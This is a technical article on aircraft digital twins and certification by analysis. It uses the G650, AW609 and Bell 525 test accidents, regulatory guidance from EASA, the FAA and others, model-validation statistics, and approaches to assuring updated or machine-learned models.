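On G650 flight 132, a twin that compared only the angle of attack with the predicted stall angle would have found nothing wrong, because 11.5° was below the predicted 12.2°. The residual between predicted and actual rolling moments would have shown that something had pushed the aircraft to the right, giving engineers strong reason to stop and look for the cause.

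Simply updating the stall angle would have been less effective. Flights 88 and 132 had a free-air stall angle of 14.2° but stalled at 11.6° and 11.0°, which are reductions of 2.6° and 3.2° near the ground. If a twin had given equal weight to these two values and the original 2°, it would have estimated a reduction of 2.6° and predicted a stall angle of 12.1° for the accident flight, still 0.9° too high. Investigators' more detailed analysis estimated the largest reduction on the earlier flights at about 3.5°, which would have given a predicted stall angle of 11.2°.

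Even a correct warning might have come too late for the pilot. The angle of attack rose from about 10° to 11.2° in roughly half a second, so a warning one degree before the stall would have left the pilot less than half a second to react. The twin would have been most useful before the flight, by showing that the take-off speeds were unachievable and that the planned manoeuvre left almost no margin. The crew's briefed limit for abandoning a take-off was a nose angle of 11°, the same angle at which the wing had stalled on flight 132.

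The crucial question about the AW609 is whether the earlier oscillations were dying away more slowly as speed increased. Engineers measure this with the damping ratio, which is zero when an oscillation neither grows nor fades. An invented aircraft might have ratios of 0.060 at 265 knots, 0.045 at 275 and 0.030 at 285. At 285 knots, each swing is still about 17 per cent smaller than the last, so the oscillations can accurately be called "self-damping" at every speed flown. But a straight line through the three values reaches zero at 305 knots. Engineers could see such a trend in a twin updated after each flight and investigate before going faster.

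ANSV gives no damping ratios for the earlier AW609 flights, so there may have been no trend in damping to find. A damping ratio measured while the pilot left the controls alone would also have missed the effect of the software's yaw commands. Engineers knew exactly what the software did, so they could have simulated a pilot opposing the roll. But the simulator lacked accurate aerodynamics for the new tail at high speed, which they needed to get the right answer.

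A simulation running during the dive might also have helped. Given the same control inputs, it would presumably have predicted a steady descent while the real aircraft rolled and yawed, and this mismatch could have triggered an alarm. The oscillation began about 19 seconds before the pilot tried to stop it, which may have been enough time to slow down gently. But engineers who had already judged the oscillations harmless might have set the alarm to ignore them.

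The Bell 525 is the hardest case. Comparing a twin with data from the two earlier turns would probably have revealed a vibration at about 6.7 Hz that the model lacked. If engineers had then fitted a correction to those flights, the twin would have predicted a vibration that fades quickly, which was correct at full rotor speed but dangerously incomplete at 92 per cent. Neither flight provided data on how a pilot's arm would move the collective at the lower frequency. A Bell control engineer told investigators that even a model with the right aerodynamics could not have been validated without the accident data.

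A twin with realistic uncertainty could still have given Bell a reason to run more tests. Its uncertainty about sustained flight at low rotor speed should have been large, because it had no data on that condition. The engineer suggested that Bell could have tested lower rotor speeds at low airspeed first, then gradually flown faster. Shaking-table tests of the collective would have supplied the missing data on the pilot's arm without any flying.

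Real-time comparison might also have given the crew a few more seconds. The shaking was distinct about seven seconds into the test, and at about 12 seconds an engineer on the ground called for the crew to stop. The rotor cut off the tail at 21 seconds. An earlier alarm could have reached the pilots before the vibration became severe, but nobody knows whether they could have recovered.

### Failures that a twin would not cure

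Better modelling would have addressed only some of the problems behind the G650 accident. Gulfstream had publicly committed to a certification date, and two days before the crash the FAA warned in writing that the schedule was unrealistic. One engineer planned the take-off tests, ran them, analysed the data and wrote the reports. His draft report on results that could have corrected the take-off speeds was awaiting review when the aircraft crashed. The group that calculated those speeds had not analysed the data itself.

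Several people had come close to identifying the problem. In February 2011 a test pilot suggested raising the safety speed, but nobody formally considered it. On the day of the accident, an engineer on the ground twice pointed out that the nose was higher than planned, and the crew carried on. No procedure required senior engineers to review an unexpected roll before the next high-risk flight. Gulfstream had investigated similar rolls on two previous aircraft, one of which had also stalled early near the ground, so it knew how to do the analysis.

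The company denied that schedule pressure had contributed, but acknowledged that its ambitious timetable might have made people reluctant to challenge assumptions. The NTSB concluded that the pressure was real and that the company's procedures were too weak to counteract it.

The other two reports do not cite schedule pressure as a cause. On the AW609, ANSV found that communication between the crew and the ground was normal and unhurried. The decision to treat the oscillations as harmless was partly technical and partly managerial, because it determined how much they were investigated before the aircraft flew faster. Most of the Bell engineers interviewed said managers had not pressured them unduly, and many described the pace as fast but reasonable.

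But Bell had removed or postponed several protections. Its test version of the engine-failure software no longer restored full power automatically when rotor speed fell below 90 per cent, because engineers wanted to test recoveries from lower rotor speeds. The low-rotor warning used the same sound as at least 21 other warnings, and the severe shaking probably made the displays unreadable. The rotor-speed display showed 90 to 100 per cent in green, a scheme taken from an earlier helicopter, and the engineers disagreed about whether that meant pilots could fly in that range continuously. An accurate model would not have restored the missing safeguards or made the warnings clearer.

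Gulfstream raised its stall-warning threshold because the warnings were interrupting tests, and a hurried team could widen a digital twin's alarm limits for the same reason. It would help to follow a rule in the US Naval Test Pilot School's manual, which the NTSB cites, that testing stops after an unexpected result until someone has analysed and explained it. To make the rule effective for a twin, a manufacturer could require people outside the test team to approve both the explanation and any change to the alarm limits.

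## How much flight testing can a model replace today?

A manufacturer can already use a model in place of some flight tests, mainly for small changes to a certified aircraft. For a new type, physical testing still supplies most of the evidence. The G650, AW609 and Bell 525 accidents show why regulators are cautious.

The US rules for large aircraft let a manufacturer show by calculation that an aircraft meets the flight requirements, if the calculations are based on test results and are as accurate as those results. A manufacturer may rely on structural analysis to show strength only for kinds of structure on which experience has shown the method to be reliable. Certification by analysis is an attempt to meet these conditions for more of the rules.

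Certification normally assumes a fixed model. The manufacturer freezes one version, uses it to produce evidence and submits both. *Enabling Model-Based Aircraft Certification* (Cook, 2025) recommends recording the exact state of the model when the authority examined it. A digital twin that keeps changing after approval would need further rules.

### Antennas, small changes and flutter

Many airliners carry a satellite antenna on top of the fuselage under a streamlined cover called a radome. Airflow over the cover could separate and shake the aircraft, so the manufacturer must show that the addition is harmless. Manufacturers have certified large antennas by analysis since the early 2000s, including on the Airbus A330-200 and the Boeing 737-8, according to *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues,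 2025), a paper by researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Boeing, Airbus and NASA. Both EASA and the FAA have accepted flow simulation (CFD) as evidence that an aircraft with a radome still complies with the vibration and buffeting rule.

Analysis works well here because the manufacturer has already flown the original aircraft and needs to predict only the difference that the radome makes. Suppose the true drag rises from 100 units to 101 and CFD overestimates drag by 5 per cent. The simulation then predicts a rise from 105 to 106.05, so its error is about 5 units in the total but only 0.05 in the change. The errors no longer cancel if the radome causes something new, such as a shock wave that the simulation misses.

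In a 2022 *Aerospace America* article by Keith Button, Willem Doeland, a structures specialist at EASA, said that virtual tests had begun to replace some physical ones on aircraft derived from certified types. The part has to resemble the certified version, and the manufacturer must have validated its model with flight and ground tests. EASA decides case by case, considering changes to the structure, materials and systems, any wider range of speed or altitude, and its experience with the manufacturer and the software. It asks for more testing the further a design is from what it knows.

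Under the US flutter rule, manufacturers use both models and flight tests. An aircraft must be free of flutter up to 15 per cent beyond its design dive speed, where the dynamic pressure is about 32 per cent higher. Test crews do not fly that fast, so analysis has to cover the last part of the range. But the manufacturer of a new type must still fly flutter tests up to the demonstrated dive speed. A modified aircraft needs these tests too, unless the manufacturer shows that the change has an insignificant effect on flutter.

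*Additional information and links*, a handout for a 2026 conference on aeroelasticity, quotes EASA guidance on comparing flutter analysis with tests. Under this guidance, engineers should consider how accurate or conservative the analysis is and how closely the structure resembles others that have been tested. If the tests and the analysis disagree, engineers have to find out why and act on it.

### What the guidance asks of a manufacturer

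The most general guidance comes from the AIAA, the US engineering society. AIAA's *When Flight Modelling Is Used to Reduce Flight Testing Supporting Aircraft Certification* (2021) sets out six tasks, which cover performance, handling, static loads and flutter. For a radome, they might look like this:

1. **Manage the configuration and process.** Record which aircraft shape, software version and settings produced each result.
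2. **Verify the models.** Show that the program solves its equations correctly.
3. **Verify that engineers applied the models correctly.** Check that the computing grid around the radome is fine enough and that the speeds and altitudes are the right ones.
4. **Validate the models.** Compare predictions with measurements, perhaps from an earlier radome of similar shape.
5. **Justify the analysis despite possible error.** Show that the remaining margin is larger than the error could plausibly be.
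6. **Assess whether the analysis applies.** Summarise why this evidence is enough for this particular rule.

The AIAA leaves the manufacturer and the regulator to decide whether an analysis is good enough for a given rule. It does not endorse particular methods.

*A guide for aircraft certification by analysis* (Mauery et al., 2021) is a contractor's report for NASA, so it is not binding. According to Bekemeyer and colleagues, it includes a research plan for quantifying uncertainty and, like the AIAA document, suggests a radome as a test case.

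EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020) proposes more specific guidance for the structures of large aircraft. EASA issued it for comment in July 2020. On 17 December 2025, EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* still listed it under review after consultation, so manufacturers could not treat it as settled policy. EASA's separate memorandum on antennas is final. Memoranda are not binding even when final, but manufacturers can use them to anticipate what the agency is likely to ask.

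In the proposal, EASA says that it approves only the results a manufacturer submits, not the software. The manufacturer still needs evidence that the software works. One check is to refine the computing grid and see whether the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts. With a second-order method, halving the grid spacing should cut the error to about a quarter. EASA expects the developers of widely used commercial programs to supply this evidence, but a manufacturer that writes its own program has to do the checks itself.

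EASA also wants the manufacturer to start with small material samples and work up to larger parts, comparing the model with tests at every level. Analysts should make their predictions before they see the test results, so they cannot adjust the model to match. If they used the model to choose the critical conditions for testing, they should use the results to check that choice. They also have to explain and justify how they calibrate the model.

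In September 2026, EUROCAE, which writes industry standards for European aviation, published *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL* (ED-342) for vertical take-off aircraft. It describes how a manufacturer can replace some or all of the flight tests of handling qualities, meaning how easily and precisely a pilot can control the aircraft, with a pilot flying a simulator. EUROCAE (2026) links the guidance to EASA's existing means of compliance for these aircraft. The simulated conditions can include gusts, failures and flight outside the normal envelope. These conditions are dangerous to fly, but the MODEL-SI team also had the least detailed data for them.

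Other bodies have written guidance for their own areas:

- SAE International's *Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft* (2025) covers aircraft and their systems but excludes structures. A simulator that regulators have approved for training pilots does not automatically qualify as certification evidence.
- *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) takes helicopter engineers from the wording of each rule to the simulation it needs, using judgements about the simulation's influence, predictability and credibility.
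- Under a UK military regulation, *Digital Models and Simulations Supporting Airworthiness-Related Decision-Making*, engineers must show that a simulation comes from a credible source and suits its intended use.

### How engineers judge a model against a test

The simplest measure of a model's accuracy is the percentage difference between prediction and test. EASA's proposal cites differences of up to 5 per cent for how far a structure bends and 10 per cent for strain as commonly accepted. The figure for strain is higher because engineers calculate strain from the deformation, and that calculation tends to magnify small errors. A difference of up to 10 per cent can also be acceptable for vibration frequencies. These values are not hard limits, and EASA may accept a larger error in a condition that is not critical.

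For flutter, engineers also have to match the shape of each vibration. They measure how far several points on the aircraft move, calculate the same movements with the model, and compare the two lists with the modal assurance criterion:

MAC = (a · t)² / [(a · a)(t · t)]

Here a is the list of calculated movements, t is the list of measured ones, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A value of 1 means identical shapes. If three points along a wing move by 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 in the test and by 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0 in the model, the MAC is 0.99, above the 0.9 or 0.95 that engineers often require. If the two inner points had moved in the opposite direction in the test, with values of −0.3 and −0.5, the MAC would be 0.38. Doubling every calculated movement leaves the MAC unchanged, so engineers need a separate check on the size of the vibration.

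None of these measures accounts for uncertainty. In its proposal, EASA therefore recommends drawing error bands around both the test result and the prediction. Complete overlap usually counts as satisfactory, though both could still be wrong. Partial overlap needs investigation, and no overlap is a reason for concern.

As with the validation rule that the MODEL-SI team first planned, a vague enough model always passes this test. Suppose that a bracket shows a strain of 1,000 ± 20 microstrain in a test and must stay below 1,150. The table compares three invented models:

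| Model | Prediction | Error | Band covers the test band (980–1,020)? | Whole band below 1,150? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,040 ± 10 | 4% | No, the bands do not touch | Yes |
| B | 1,080 ± 150 | 8% | Yes | No, it reaches 1,230 |
| C | 1,040 ± 60 | 4% | Yes | Yes |

Model B passes the overlap test because its uncertainty band is so wide. Model A is closer to the truth but fails because its band is far too narrow. Model C makes the same prediction as A with a more realistic uncertainty, and only C passes both checks. A regulator that required both checks would discourage bands that are too narrow or too wide.

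With many measurements, engineers can also count how often the band contains the real value. A 95 per cent band should contain roughly 95 per cent of new measurements. A much lower share means the predictions are less certain than claimed, while a share near 100 per cent may mean the band is too wide to be useful.

### Predicting a modified aircraft from the original

An aircraft that has never flown has no flight data from which to calculate an error band. Denham, Patil and colleagues, in *Framework for Estimating Performance and Associated Uncertainty for Modified Aircraft Configurations*, suggest borrowing the band from the aircraft it was based on. They start with an inexpensive model of the original, usually from CFD, and use flight data to calculate a correction. They then use the inexpensive method again to estimate the effect of the modification. The two versions of their approach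 differ in whether they keep the correction:

tuned model: new value = original model + flight correction + calculated change ± small band

baseline model: new value = original model + calculated change ± large band

Suppose CFD gives a lift coefficient of 0.50 for the original aircraft and flight tests give 0.53. Adding 0.03 to the CFD result corrects for this difference and reduces the error bound from 0.04 to 0.01. If CFD predicts that a modification will lower the coefficient by 0.02, the corrected model gives 0.51 ± 0.01 and the uncorrected model gives 0.48 ± 0.04. The corrected model is more useful if the correction still applies to the new shape, but otherwise the uncorrected model is safer.

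Denham and colleagues tested both versions on a detailed simulation of the Generic Transport Model, a NASA research aircraft. They treated its output as flight data, with turbulence and sensor noise added, and used a simplified linear version as the inexpensive model. Thousands of simulated flights gave a band meant to contain 95 per cent of the results. The table shows how much of the "flight data" for each modified aircraft fell inside:

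| Modification | Tuned model | Baseline model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more mass, spread evenly | 94% | Not reported |
| 10% more mass, small shift in centre of gravity | 77% | 98% |
| 10% more mass, large shift in centre of gravity | 19% | 21% |

Shifting the mass changed how strongly the aircraft resisted rotation, an effect the simple model left out. For the small shift, the baseline version did better because its band was wider, not because its prediction was more accurate. For the large shift, even the wider band missed about four-fifths of the data.

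The researchers could calculate these percentages only because they had simulated flights of the modified aircraft. A manufacturer using the method to avoid such flights would not know whether the figure for its own band was closer to 94 per cent or 19 per cent. Denham and colleagues have not yet defined how large a modification can be before the method fails. The example is partly artificial, since an engineer who moved that much mass would normally recalculate the resistance to rotation, but a real modification could change something nobody had thought to calculate.

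In a dissertation with the same title, Denham (2022) applied the method to NASA's X-57 Maxwell, a twin-engined Tecnam P2006T that NASA was converting to electric power in stages. Flight data existed only for the unconverted Tecnam. The test crew had not recorded the exact wind or throttle setting, so the error bands were much larger than the aircraft's actual motion. The bands contained almost all of a flight segment that Denham had held back, but this was a weak test because they were so wide.

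Denham then predicted the behaviour of two later versions, one with electric motors and one that also had a new wing. The two predictions were almost the same. The real difference may have been small, but the correction for the original aircraft was larger than the calculated effect of either change, so it may have hidden the difference. Denham predicted a maximum roll rate just under 7 degrees per second and judged it acceptable, but had no throttle data and so could not assess climb performance, a critical certification requirement. NASA ended the project in 2023 without flying the X-57, so nobody could check the predictions against the converted aircraft.

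### A thousand simulated engine failures

*Probabilistic Analysis of Aircraft Using Multi-Fidelity Aerodynamics Databases* (Mukhopadhaya, 2022) converts uncertainty into an estimated chance of passing a specific FAA test. With one engine out, the aircraft must roll from a 30-degree bank on one side to a 30-degree bank on the other within 11 seconds, and the failed engine must be the one whose loss makes the roll harder.

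The aircraft was a generic airliner with a T-shaped tail, similar to the Bombardier CRJ700. Mukhopadhaya had aerodynamic data from a simple vortex method that takes seconds per case, 150 CFD simulations, and experiments in wind and water tunnels, and used Gaussian processes to combine them into curves with uncertainty bands. Random draws from within the bands produced 1,000 slightly different versions of the aircraft, each consistent with the data.

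A simulator then calculated the control movements that each version would need to complete the roll in time. Mukhopadhaya measured the result as a margin:

margin = 1 − (largest deflection needed ÷ largest deflection available)

An aircraft that needs 20 degrees of aileron and has 25 available has a margin of 0.2. A margin below zero is a failure.

All 1,000 versions passed, which is unsurprising for an aircraft modelled on one that is already certified. To produce some failures, Mukhopadhaya cut the aileron limit from 25 to 15 degrees and the rudder limit from 30 to 20, and stopped using the spoilers, panels on the wing that also help the aircraft roll. The share that failed then depended heavily on the data:

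| Data used | Average roll margin | Versions failing in roll |
|---|---|---|
| Vortex method | 0.23 | 6.0% |
| Vortex method and CFD | 0.16 | 15.1% |
| All three sources | 0.01 | 39.2% |
| Tunnel experiments only | 0.05 | 30.8% |

The vortex method, the cheapest source of data, gave the lowest failure rate because it overestimated how well the ailerons work. On average, the aircraft needed 11.6 of the 15 available degrees of aileron in the vortex model, and 14.9 in the model that used all three sources. The vortex model's uncertainty band was wide but centred on the wrong value. When Mukhopadhaya used only part of the tunnel data, the failure rate rose to between 55 and 96 per cent. The estimated failure rate for the same aircraft therefore ranged from 6 to 96 per cent, depending on the data used to build the model.

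The original result, with no failures, is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 1,000 random trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That calculation covers only the uncertainties in the model. Mukhopadhaya did not have the raw tunnel readings and so assumed an experimental uncertainty, generally 5 per cent of each coefficient's range. The simulator calculated the control inputs for a preset path and did not include a pilot reacting to the aircraft.

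Mukhopadhaya does not expect the method to replace real tests soon, but recommends it for finding weak designs early. In the example with all three data sources, raising the aileron limit from 15 to about 18 degrees would have let all 1,000 versions pass.

### Would replacing more flights make aircraft safer?

Supporters point first to cost and time. Cook, an engineer at Northrop Grumman, cites a cost of about €2.4 billion for the initial certification of the Airbus A350-900, roughly a fifth of the programme's budget. Alonso told Button that manufacturers typically need 12 to 18 months to fly all the certification manoeuvres. Rob Gregg, then chief aerodynamicist for Boeing's commercial aircraft, thought that analysis could eventually replace half of the flight conditions, but the use he described at the time was for minor changes, such as adding an antenna already certified on a related aircraft.

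Replacing dangerous flights could also save lives, and a simulation might have prevented the 2011 G650 crash. But as of 2022, that was the most recent fatal accident during certification tests of an airliner or business jet. Removing more tests would therefore prevent few deaths among test crews, while an error in the model could endanger passengers in every aircraft of the type.

The most dangerous tests are among the hardest to simulate. Alonso told Button that standard CFD predicts smooth flow well but struggles near the stall. Its estimates of maximum lift can differ by 10 to 15 per cent from those of large eddy simulation, a more detailed method that he considers more accurate. Stall speed is inversely proportional to the square root of maximum lift, so an error of that size changes the predicted stall speed by about 5 to 8 per cent, or 6 to 10 knots for a stall speed of 120 knots. The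 tolerance in the G650 tests was 2 knots.

In 2022, simulating a whole aircraft in an extreme manoeuvre with the more detailed method took 10,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Alonso expected it to become as cheap to run as standard CFD within five to ten years. Faster computing will help with accuracy, but someone will still have to measure the remaining error. Alonso said that the margin of error was unknown for many certification conditions, and that none of the research into quantifying it was ready for use. He wanted simulations to be as good as flight tests, which also have errors from wind, temperature and small flaws in the wing.

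Gregg also argued that models could cover failures that no pilot could safely test, such as several engines failing together. This argument is strong because a flight programme can test only a few of the possible combinations. But Cook notes that most modelling work has focused on aircraft with working systems, even though many airworthiness rules concern failures. A manufacturer could simulate thousands of failures without having measurements to check any of the results. Engineers might first validate the model on single failures that crews can test safely, then extend it to combinations. That would help only if the failures do not interact in ways the model omits.

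Northrop Grumman has proposed a nine-level scale for how well engineers have validated a model. The level depends on the quality of the data, how thoroughly others have reviewed the model and how well its uncertainty is known. The company suggests requiring level eight for certification by analysis.

### An agreed test case without a pass mark

Bekemeyer and colleagues are asking the industry to compare its methods on one problem. They have added a radome about 3 metres long, 1.2 metres wide and 33 centimetres high to the NASA Common Research Model, an airliner shape that many groups have studied. Participants must calculate the air pressure on the radome, the resulting loads on the pins that hold it, and the pins' reserve strength. They must also state how confident they are that the design meets the rules. Results are due at a conference in January 2027.

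The flight conditions run from normal cruise to a dive at 370 knots, and in some the aircraft flies partly sideways. The dynamic pressure in that dive is about 1.8 times its cruise value, so the loads would be much higher even if the pattern of airflow did not change. Participants need not model bird strikes, vibration, heat or damage, which Bekemeyer and colleagues say usually determine the design of a real radome. They chose a task that regulators already let manufacturers do by analysis because they want to develop methods for rules where no accepted approach exists.

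They have not settled how confident a manufacturer needs to be, because that will take further discussion with the authorities. The choice could change the design. Suppose the predicted load on a pin is 20 kilonewtons with a standard deviation of 3, and the errors are normally distributed. A pin that can carry 26 kilonewtons would be strong enough with 97.7 per cent confidence. Alonso told Button he would want at least 99.9999 per cent, which would require a 34-kilonewton pin, about a third stronger. At that level the answer depends on the extreme end of the distribution, where engineers have almost no data to check whether the errors are still normally distributed.

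## Can a model that keeps changing be approved?

Certification by analysis relies on a frozen model, while a digital twin is useful because engineers keep changing it. Updating the twin after approval probably makes it match the aircraft better, but no regulator has examined the new version. Engineers can keep the approval by leaving the twin unchanged, but it then becomes an ordinary simulation of the aircraft as it used to be.

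### What an update does to earlier evidence

Suppose version 1 of a twin predicted the elevator angle to within 0.3 degrees on ten flights. Those comparisons apply only to version 1. If engineers then change the pitch stiffness, version 2 will give different predictions for the same flights, and the engineers must repeat the comparisons. They can do this without new flights by feeding the recorded control movements into version 2.

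But if the engineers used those ten flights to choose the new stiffness, good agreement is partly guaranteed. For a model of the right form, with p coefficients fitted by least squares to n independent measurements with noise variance σ², the average squared errors are:

on the measurements used for fitting: σ² (1 − p/n)

on new measurements at the same conditions: σ² (1 + p/n)

When a model's four coefficients are fitted to 12 measurements, its squared error looks half as large as it really is. With 12 coefficients, the fit would be perfect but would give no evidence of how well the model predicts the next flight. The gap between apparent and true error almost disappears when there are thousands of independent measurements for each coefficient, so it matters less for a short list of coefficients than for a neural network with thousands of weights. These calculations don't cover new conditions,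 where a model of the wrong form can be much further off.

Engineers can use the same flight to test a twin and to update it if they record the twin's prediction before take-off, compare it with the measurements afterwards, and only then use the measurements to update the twin. The comparison is fair evidence about the version that made the prediction, but the update replaces that version. A twin updated after every flight can therefore have a long record of good predictions even though its current version has never been tested. The record does support the updating procedure, since it shows how well newly updated versions usually predict the next flight.

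Engineers can also carry some evidence forward by comparing the two versions with each other:

error of new version ≤ error of old version + difference between the versions

Engineers can calculate the difference between the old and new versions of a twin at as many conditions as they like without flying. If flight tests showed that the old version was within 5 per cent of the measured values, and the new version never differs from the old one by more than 1 per cent, the new version is within 6 per cent wherever the 5 per cent figure holds. This comparison can show that an update did little harm, but not that it improved the twin. Engineers also have to compare each update with the version they validated, because ten updates of 1 per cent each could add up to about 10 per cent.

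### The cost of fresh validation flights

Larger updates need flights that played no part in the calibration. Suppose that a programme has 40 flights and holds out ten to validate each new version. Engineers build version 1 from physics and wind-tunnel data. After each validation, they can use those ten flights to calibrate the next version, but not to validate again:

| Version | Flights available for calibration | Flights held out for validation | Unused flights left |
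|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1–10 | 30 |
| 2 | 1–10 | 11–20 | 20 |
| 3 | 1–20 | 21–30 | 10 |
| 4 | 1–30 | 31–40 | 0 |

Validating four versions uses up all 40 flights. Engineers could calibrate a fifth with the data from all 40, but would need ten more flights to validate it.

Ten flights are not much evidence either. If the twin stays within tolerance on all ten, its true miss rate on similar flights could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Twenty flights without a miss lower that limit to 14 per cent, and 40 lower it to 7 per cent. Showing a rate below 1 per cent would take 299 flights without a miss. With a fixed number of flights, more frequent updates therefore leave weaker evidence for each version.

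Testing each new version on the same ten flights would save money but weaken the test. A version that misses the tolerance on one flight in five, for example, has an 11 per cent chance of passing all ten by luck. If engineers try five equally poor versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 43 per cent. Results from the same flights would not be fully independent, which lowers the figure, but adjusting each version to fix the last one's misses would raise it.

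The same validation flights can be used to test a limited number of versions if the test is stricter. A separate team could keep the flights secret and report only whether each version passed. If the engineers may submit up to five versions and must stop at the first pass, 16 secret flights give the same assurance as ten flights used once. Giving each of the five versions its own ten flights would take 50. The engineers cannot calibrate the model with the secret flights while those flights are still used for testing.

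Engineers should hold out whole flights instead of random readings. Readings taken a fiftieth of a second apart are almost identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the test data into the calibration data. The held-out flights also have to cover the conditions in which engineers will use the twin, because ten cruise flights provide no evidence of its accuracy in a stall.

### EASA: learning assurance for frozen models

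Regulators have discussed changing models most in their work on machine learning. Conventional software assurance depends on tracing, in which engineers derive detailed requirements from general ones and show that the software meets each of them. Neural networks can't be traced this way because training sets their weights from data, and no requirement explains any particular weight.

EASA's response is learning assurance, which it developed in a concept paper on machine learning. The paper's second issue, from March 2024, defines it as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements, work on new data, and remain robust in foreseeable conditions.

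Developers must define the component's operational design domain (the conditions in which it is meant to work) and show that their data represents those conditions. They must also keep separate data for training, validation and testing. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), EASA had not told developers how to define the domain, so they have to work that out themselves, even though everything else depends on it.

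EASA's concept paper covers only models "frozen" at the time of approval. EASA also said it would initially refuse machine-learned components at the two highest assurance levels, which engineers normally assign where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. A stall-warning system that relied on a learned correction could therefore be refused even if the correction never changed after approval.

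EASA has since begun turning the paper into rules. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade article on the proposal, EASA explains that for now it does not permit continuous learning during operations in certified environments. Developers have to train the model offline and introduce updates through a controlled, documented process. EASA also expects the model to be monitored in service for changes in performance.

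*EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists the first proposal among its recent work but not the second.

In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says it adds reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and more advanced automation. Developers can finish reinforcement learning in a simulator before approval, so its inclusion does not mean EASA would accept a model that learns in service.

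The approach EASA describes in the conference paper is also relevant to twins used only for engineering work. Under it, a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If an organisation relies on the output for safety without this check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A twin that suggests test points might therefore need little formal approval if a crew then approaches those points in small steps and takes measurements, but a twin whose prediction replaces a test flight would need much more.

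### The FAA and the joint industry standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed once training ends, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. A manufacturer can use service data to train a new version of learned AI, but each version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA recognises that this limits how often models can be updated, and wants methods that keep the assurance effort proportionate to the change.

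The FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version of learning AI, which keeps changing in use. The safety argument would have to cover the learning process itself or the environment in which the system learns. The agency suggests this might require new regulations, with active monitoring or repeated certification. It gave the work low priority and expected it to stay at an early research stage for more than three years, until at least the second half of 2027. It thought international methods for highly critical learned AI, which is fixed after training, might be possible in three to five years.

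AIA, the trade association of US aerospace manufacturers, also wants regulators to treat learned AI, which is fixed after training, separately from learning AI, which keeps changing. Regulators could then approve fixed models before deciding how to handle changing ones.

The FAA's progress since 2024 has been hard to see from outside the agency. It had planned a draft policy on AI in aircraft certification for late 2024 and position papers on particular uses for early 2026. On 28 September 2026, its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on any subject, though the AI documents could have been published earlier. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report published in June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems, but the work behind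 it ended in 2024.

The FAA and EASA both expect to use a standard from a joint working group of SAE International and EUROCAE (G-34 at SAE, WG-114 at EUROCAE). In 2024 the FAA gave no completion date, and EASA described the standard as still in development. The group was still on the agenda of EASA's AI conference in August 2025 (EASA, 2025). EASA's September 2026 conference paper mentions no published standard, which suggests that the group had not finished. The FAA describes the planned standard as one for learned AI, which stays fixed in use, so even a finished version would probably not explain how to approve a twin that updates itself in flight.

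A twin need not contain any machine learning. If engineers use least squares to re-estimate a dozen coefficients in ordinary equations of motion, the concept paper's rules for learned components might not apply. The engineers would still need to show which version of the twin produced each result and how they validated that version.

### An assurance case for a twin of London's airspace

Engineers can track what an update affects with an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a general claim to the evidence for it. They have used assurance cases for safety-critical systems for decades. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a digital twin of the airspace over England that London's area control centre manages. Keane, Pepper and colleagues work at the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, the UK's main provider of air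 traffic control.

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of air traffic rather than of a single airframe. The twin uses records of over 20 million flights since 2016 and a live data feed. It reproduces traffic, simulates how aircraft respond to controllers' instructions, and provides an environment to train and test AI agents for air traffic control. The simulation adds learned corrections for thrust, drag and airspeed to the BADA performance model.

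An assurance case has seven kinds of element:

| Element | Purpose | Example from the airspace twin |
|---|---|---|
| Goal claim | States what the whole case must support | The twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses |
| Context | Limits the claim | Civil traffic between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, and basic controller training |
| Strategy | Groups related claims | Accuracy of the simulated flight paths |
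| Property claim | Makes a specific statement that people can check | The simulation reproduces the spread of behaviour among descending Boeing 737-800s |
| Evidence | Supports a property claim | Statistical distances between simulated and recorded airspeeds |
| Assumption | States what the argument takes for granted | Airspeed is a relevant quantity to compare |
| Justification | Explains a choice | The model learns airspeed directly, and airspeed is a guide to distance travelled |

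Keane and colleagues divide the argument into four strategies that follow the data through the twin. The first compares the processed data with the real world, the second compares the twin's replay of past traffic with the processed data, and the third compares the simulated flight paths with the replay. The fourth concerns the AI agents that use the twin. This order helps to locate errors. If a simulated aircraft ends up in the wrong place but the replay was correct, the fault is in the path prediction, not the radar data.

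The same order shows what an update affects. If engineers retrain the model of descending 737-800s, they need new evidence for the claim about that model and for any agents that learned from the old version, but the evidence about radar data still holds. A change to the data processing could affect all four strategies. Keane and colleagues keep the software under version control, with documented releases. They also use large language models to write practice scenarios and make a separate claim for each language model, so evidence about GPT-5 does not count for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

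Under the plan, the twin would also check continuously whether live traffic stayed within preset bounds and whether the data was recent enough. If traffic went outside the bounds, the twin would warn the agents not to rely on its predictions.

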